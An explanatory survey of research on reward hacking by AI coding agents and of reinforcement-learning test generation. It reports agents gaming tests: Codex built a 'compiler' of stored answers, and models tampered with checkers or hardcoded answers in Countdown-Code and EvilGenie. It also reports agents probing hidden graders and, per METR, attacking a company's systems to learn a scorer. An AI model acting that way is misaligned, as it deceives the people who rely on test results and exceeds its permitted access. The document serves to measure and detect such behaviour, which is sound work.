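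| What earned a reward | Tests with the right answer | Inputs that broke the faulty program | Tests that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and damaging inputs, counted separately | 44.7% | 62.6% | 30.1% |
| Only tests that did both | 67.7% | 47.5% | 29.7% |

Inputs that break programs are often unusual, which makes their correct outputs hard to predict. Changing the reward made the tests either better at breaking programs or more accurate, but the share of usable tests stayed near 30%. With a 7-billion-parameter tester, training the code model and tester against each other raised that share from 34.0% to 37.0% and accuracy from 71.6% to 74.4%. Only 14.4% of the untrained model's tests were usable, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself rather than from training the models against each other.

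*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, which alternates between training a model that writes tests and a model that writes code. To keep the tester from earning full marks for validity with a single trivial test, UTRL sets a minimum number of tests. If the tester writes fewer, its validity score is the number of valid tests divided by that minimum. With a minimum of ten, for example, one valid test would score 10% instead of 100%.

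Their coder solved 15.3% of 945 competition problems, slightly below the 15.9% for a coder trained on the dataset's own tests but above the under 12% for one trained on tests written by GPT-4o. A third round of the contest brought no notable improvement in the tester.

In CURE, one model writes both code and tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from Code-A1's, reward its code only for passing existing tests. Writing easy tests therefore can't raise the reward for code. A program that passes every existing test counts as correct, and each new test earns a reward according to how it treats the model's programs:

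- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

With six correct programs and ten wrong ones, a test that passes all six correct programs and catches seven wrong ones earns a reward of 7. A test that fails one correct program and lets three wrong ones through earns −3. When the reward in CURE depended only on passing all the correct programs, the model learned to write more permissive tests. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

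CURE doesn't need reference code, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that it still needs a reference. It uses the existing tests to decide which programs are correct, and this limits what the tester can learn. The faulty threeSum program passed all eight tests in its dataset, so CURE's rule would label it correct. A new test that exposed the duplicates would then fail a "correct" program and could never earn a positive reward.

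The CURE team also worked out when generated tests can pick the best of several programs even though some of the tests are wrong. On average, each test gives a correct program this lead over a wrong one:

lead = v × (1 − a) − (1 − v) × b

Here v is the share of tests that are correct, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that it passes a wrong test. If the lead is positive and the tests are independent, the correct program will almost certainly score higher with enough tests. Suppose only 40% of the tests are correct, a is 0.5 and b is 0.1. The lead is 0.14, so the method works even though most of the tests are wrong. If b rises to 0.4, the lead becomes −0.04, and adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to score higher. This could happen if the coder and the tester misread the problem in the same way.

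### Tests that reject correct work

Even a correct reference solution can lead to a bad test. The threeSum problem doesn't specify an order for the answers, but the tests compare the program's output with one exact list. A correct program that returned the same sets in a different order would fail.

Adding tests makes a correct program more likely to fail at least one of them. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of failing a correct program because it requires something the problem didn't specify. If these errors are independent, a correct program has about a 5% chance of failing at least one of five tests, and a 63% chance with 100 tests. A team that adds tests to catch more wrong programs therefore has to check the new tests more strictly.

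In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems that Ahmed and Shinnar used. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems on which models did badly, but the roughly 82 flawed problems it found already make up 16% of the benchmark.

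A model that remembers the original solution can still pass a test that demands an unstated detail. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. In a separate 2026 audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the 731 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to be broken, which is enough to hide a difference of several points between two strong models.

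## Coding agents judged by visible and held-out tests

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and keep revising its work. It may write far more code than anyone will read, so developers often judge the code by whether it passes their tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading test results can be when an agent writes a large program from scratch.

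The benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each task has a written specification, starter code, visible tests that each check one feature, and held-out tests that combine features.

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. One visible test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, and another might count the rows in each group. A held-out test could require both in a single query, to find the departments with more than ten employees. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference program for each task passes every test in both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the visible and held-out scores.

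### Near-perfect visible scores

The team tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several different models. A search method called each agent repeatedly to improve its program:

- Linear revises one program over and over and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- AIDE branches out, usually building on whichever program has the best visible score so far.

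All four researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, but the results don't clearly favour AIDE. It produced the best held-out scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode. Visible scores were close to perfect in most combinations of agent and search method, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three methods.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

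The larger programs also had thinner tests. The last column here divides the average length by the average number of visible tests.

| Length of reference program | Average length | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from having fewer tests for each part of the program. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of visible tests.

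### A compiler made of stored answers

The most extreme result came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into processor instructions. The 46 visible tests were short C programs. In one run, Codex put them through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output, so it couldn't compile anything that wasn't in the table.

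| Program | Length | Visible score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored outputs | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |
| Real compiler from earlier in the run | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |

AIDE was running the search, and it chose the table because of its higher visible score.

A simplicity penalty would not have changed the choice. With a penalty of c points per 1,000 lines, the table would score 97 − 2.9c and the real compiler 53 − 7.9c. The table would lead by 44 + 5c, so a larger penalty would increase its lead.

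With more tests, the table would become the longer program. It has about 63 lines per test, so if it grows in proportion to the tests, it would pass the other program's 7,900 lines at about 125 tests, 2.7 times the current number. Even then, the length penalty would have to be large enough to cancel the table's 44-point lead, and it would also lower the scores of good compilers such as the reference compiler, which passes every test and has about 50,000 lines.

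| Visible tests | Length of the table | Smallest penalty that puts the real compiler first | Cost of that penalty to the reference compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 2,900 lines | None is enough | |
| 200 | 12,600 lines | 9.3 points per 1,000 lines | 467 points |
| 345 | 21,750 lines | 3.2 points per 1,000 lines | 159 points |
| 1,000 | 63,000 lines | 0.8 points per 1,000 lines | 40 points |

The third row shows what would happen if all 299 held-out tests became visible too. A penalty strong enough to reject the table would then also rank the half-working compiler above the reference compiler. A single penalty could put the reference compiler first and the table last only if there were more than about 750 tests.

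These are rough calculations from SpecBench's figures, and Zhao and colleagues do not report them. They assume that the table still scores 97% and the real compiler 53%, and that neither the real compiler nor the reference compiler gets longer. Counting lines is also crude, because the agent could put the whole table on one very long line. Measuring length in bits would prevent that, but the Occam bound would still guarantee little for a table that grows as fast as the tests.

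A few new tests would have exposed the table with much less effort. The table would fail all of ten new tests, while a compiler that passes 43% of held-out programs has only a 0.4% chance of doing so if the results are independent.

Developers can easily make new tests for this task by generating C programs and getting the right outputs from GCC, as the agent did. They would have to remove GCC from the machine that runs the final tests, because a fake compiler that passed its input to GCC would pass the new tests too.

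### Longer searches and richer tests

More searching didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code was fairly small at first but grew later in the search. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often got larger. The typical gap for Autoresearch changed less over the search but never reached zero.

The appendix to SpecBench describes an earlier study by the same team, in which agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips. The team counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a whole model. The share of such results rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This count may include some legitimate speedups, since a faster kernel barely shortens training if it accounts for only a small part of the training time.

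The team also had the agent review its own work for signs of reward hacking. When it did this after every new best score, the hacking rate on kernels fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On ten problems in scheduling, packing and similar areas, the same review raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

Reward hacking can fall even when systems are selected by score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote AIDE's own code and selected versions by a numerical grade. On kernel tasks not used for selection, the original version hacked 55% of the time, and two successive later versions did so 39% and 32% of the time. The experiment doesn't show which changes caused the drop.

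Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, some about as hard as the held-out ones, and left the held-out tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points, so its improvement amounts to about three tests.

Their explanation is that extra tests help an agent that could already combine the features but didn't need to do so to pass the original tests. A compiler's parts depend heavily on one another, so the agent had trouble passing many more tests at once.

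The gap can also shrink without the program getting better, for example when harder visible tests lower the visible score and the held-out score stays the same. Some agents produced compilers that didn't work, with a gap of 0 points, while the real 7,900-line compiler had a gap of 10 points. A developer choosing between programs should therefore compare their held-out scores, not their gaps.

### Claude's C compiler

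Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It has 186,000 lines of code and passes all of the GCC torture suite, more than 900 C programs for testing compilers. Its developers had used this suite as their visible tests. On SpecBench's compiler task, it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Agents using AIDE on this task had a median gap of 55 points.

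The compiler handled valid programs well, but it often accepted invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The torture suite checks that correct programs give correct results, but not that a compiler rejects invalid ones. The last column below is an estimate from the overall score. It assumes the compiler passed every torture program and all but two of the programs that combine features.

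| Held-out tests | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs that combine features | 88 | 86 |
| Programs from the torture suite | 150 | 150 |
| Invalid programs it should reject | 61 | 13 |

On these estimates, the gap depends heavily on the mix of held-out tests. Without the invalid programs, the held-out score would be 99% and the gap would disappear. Without the torture programs, which weren't really held out from this compiler, the score would be 66% and the gap 31 points.

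Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as reward hacking too, although they describe a working compiler that nobody had tested on invalid programs. The compiler resembles the patches from repair tools that fail on cases the visible tests don't cover. Deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected, and the most common problem was code that handled each feature separately. One SQL database scored 100% on visible tests and 35% on held-out tests because the code that grouped rows couldn't use columns from a joined table. They say the agent that wrote it wasn't deliberately hacking.

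### Separating hacks from honest mistakes

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that passing visible tests but failing hidden ones doesn't prove reward hacking, because ordinary bugs have the same effect. They built a task that avoids this ambiguity. The model must reach a target number using each of the numbers it is given once. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, for example, it could answer 2 × 3 + 7.

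One file contains the puzzle and another contains the code that checks the answer. The model can edit both, so it could change the target to 12 and answer 2 + 3 + 7, or make the checker accept anything. The researchers separately check each answer against the original puzzle. Unlike SpecBench's visible tests, the unaltered checker accepts only correct answers, so a wrong answer that passes must involve tampering. A gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence of hacking.

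The researchers used this task to study how models learn to cheat. They trained eight models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the visible checker, and two learned to tamper. They then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After further reinforcement learning, several of these models tampered too, one of them on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before training that model, its tampering stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles.

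For ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues had another language model judge whether each solution was a hack. The judge had moderate to substantial agreement with human reviewers (0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Among one model's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the judge flagged 4% as hacks before the Countdown training and 41% afterwards.

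EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the same difficulty. The team compared scores from a grader with a known weakness to scores from a secure one, and found that many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs.

Weak tests don't necessarily teach a model to exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models on the same problems, once with about three tests per problem and once with about a hundred. With the main model, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart on held-out problems. Zhang confirmed that at least 48% of the programs that earned a reward but failed the stronger tests were wrong. The untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs, so training probably didn't teach it a new exploit. The experiment covers only small models, short programs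 and 400 training steps.

### Held-out tests compared with model judges

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests added little beyond a language model's reading of the code. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems and let the agents read and edit the visible tests. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and the researchers examined each.

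| What they found | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Reward hack | 7 |
| Shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Honest solution that is too slow | 3 |
| Honest solution that misses an unusual case | 1 |

Only half of the submissions with a gap between visible and held-out scores were clear reward hacks. Some bad solutions showed no gap. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and held-out test, and some of its attempts to hardcode answers failed even the visible tests.

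On problems with clear rules, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no hacks that the researchers know of. This is weak evidence that judges are reliable, because there were only 12 confirmed cases of hacking or similar misbehaviour. The researchers also mainly reviewed submissions that at least one automated method had flagged, so they could have missed hacks that no method detected.

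Judges do worse on larger programs. *ImpossibleBench* alters tests to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passes must have cheated by breaking the instructions. Judges detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% in full software projects. SpecBench's programs are much longer than contest solutions, so the result from Gabor and colleagues may not apply to them.

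Faulty tests can encourage hacking. Nine of the EvilGenie problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. Codex hardcoded answers on 44% of these problems, but on only 0.7% of the others. The wording of the instructions also affected cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. On one set of contradictory short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with looser instructions, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and report flawed tests.

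Researchers may also disagree about whether stronger models hack more because they measure hacking differently. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps, partly because they were better at making features work together. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) counted runs that exploited the evaluation and found 403 among 1,326, with more capable agents exploiting it more often. The SpecBench gap combines two effects, since a stronger model can be better at both writing software and finding loopholes.

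Held-out tests can't detect when an agent has copied a correct fix from the web, because the copied fix passes them. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor, which sells a rival coding model, restricted its access to the internet and to the projects' later history.

Hiding all the tests removes the easiest thing to exploit, but an agent may still look for the grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026) hid its grading from 14 models and found attempts to exploit it in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the benchmark checked with separate, untouched copies of the code. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had attacked a real company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer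 worked.

### Loosening tests that are too strict

A gap can also come from held-out tests that reject correct programs. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for such tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI's audits had already found many. In one task, a date form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the problem report never mentions. A repair that returned the date as entered would stop the crash but fail the test.

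The researchers had two language models rate every task and flagged only those whose tests both models rated as too strict. On tasks that people or earlier results had already classified, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. The 30 best systems on Verified solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

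Harder tasks could also produce that difference, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and then regraded patches that had failed.

| Tasks on Verified | Failed patches that passed looser tests |
|---|---|
| Flagged as too strict | 61% of 2,186 |
| Not flagged by either model, forced loosening | 29% |

The second row serves as a check. The model left the tests on unflagged tasks alone when it was free to, so the 29% comes from loosening tests that probably didn't need it. Some of the patches that passed as a result were presumably wrong, and the 61% may include wrong patches too. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would raise the 30 systems' scores by up to 12 percentage points, which is probably too generous.

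The same problem could inflate a gap on SpecBench. If a program passes all its visible tests and 70% of its held-out tests, the gap is 30 points. If a third of the failures come from tests that reject correct behaviour, the gap should be 20 points. SpecBench's reference programs pass every test, but another correct program might still fail some.

### Scoring runs that cheat

When evaluators agree that a model cheated, they still have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators leave those runs out, and 60% if cheating counts as success.

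The choice can greatly change METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the example, the horizon would be below, at or above 20 hours depending on the choice. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a ten-point difference can move the horizon a long way. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.
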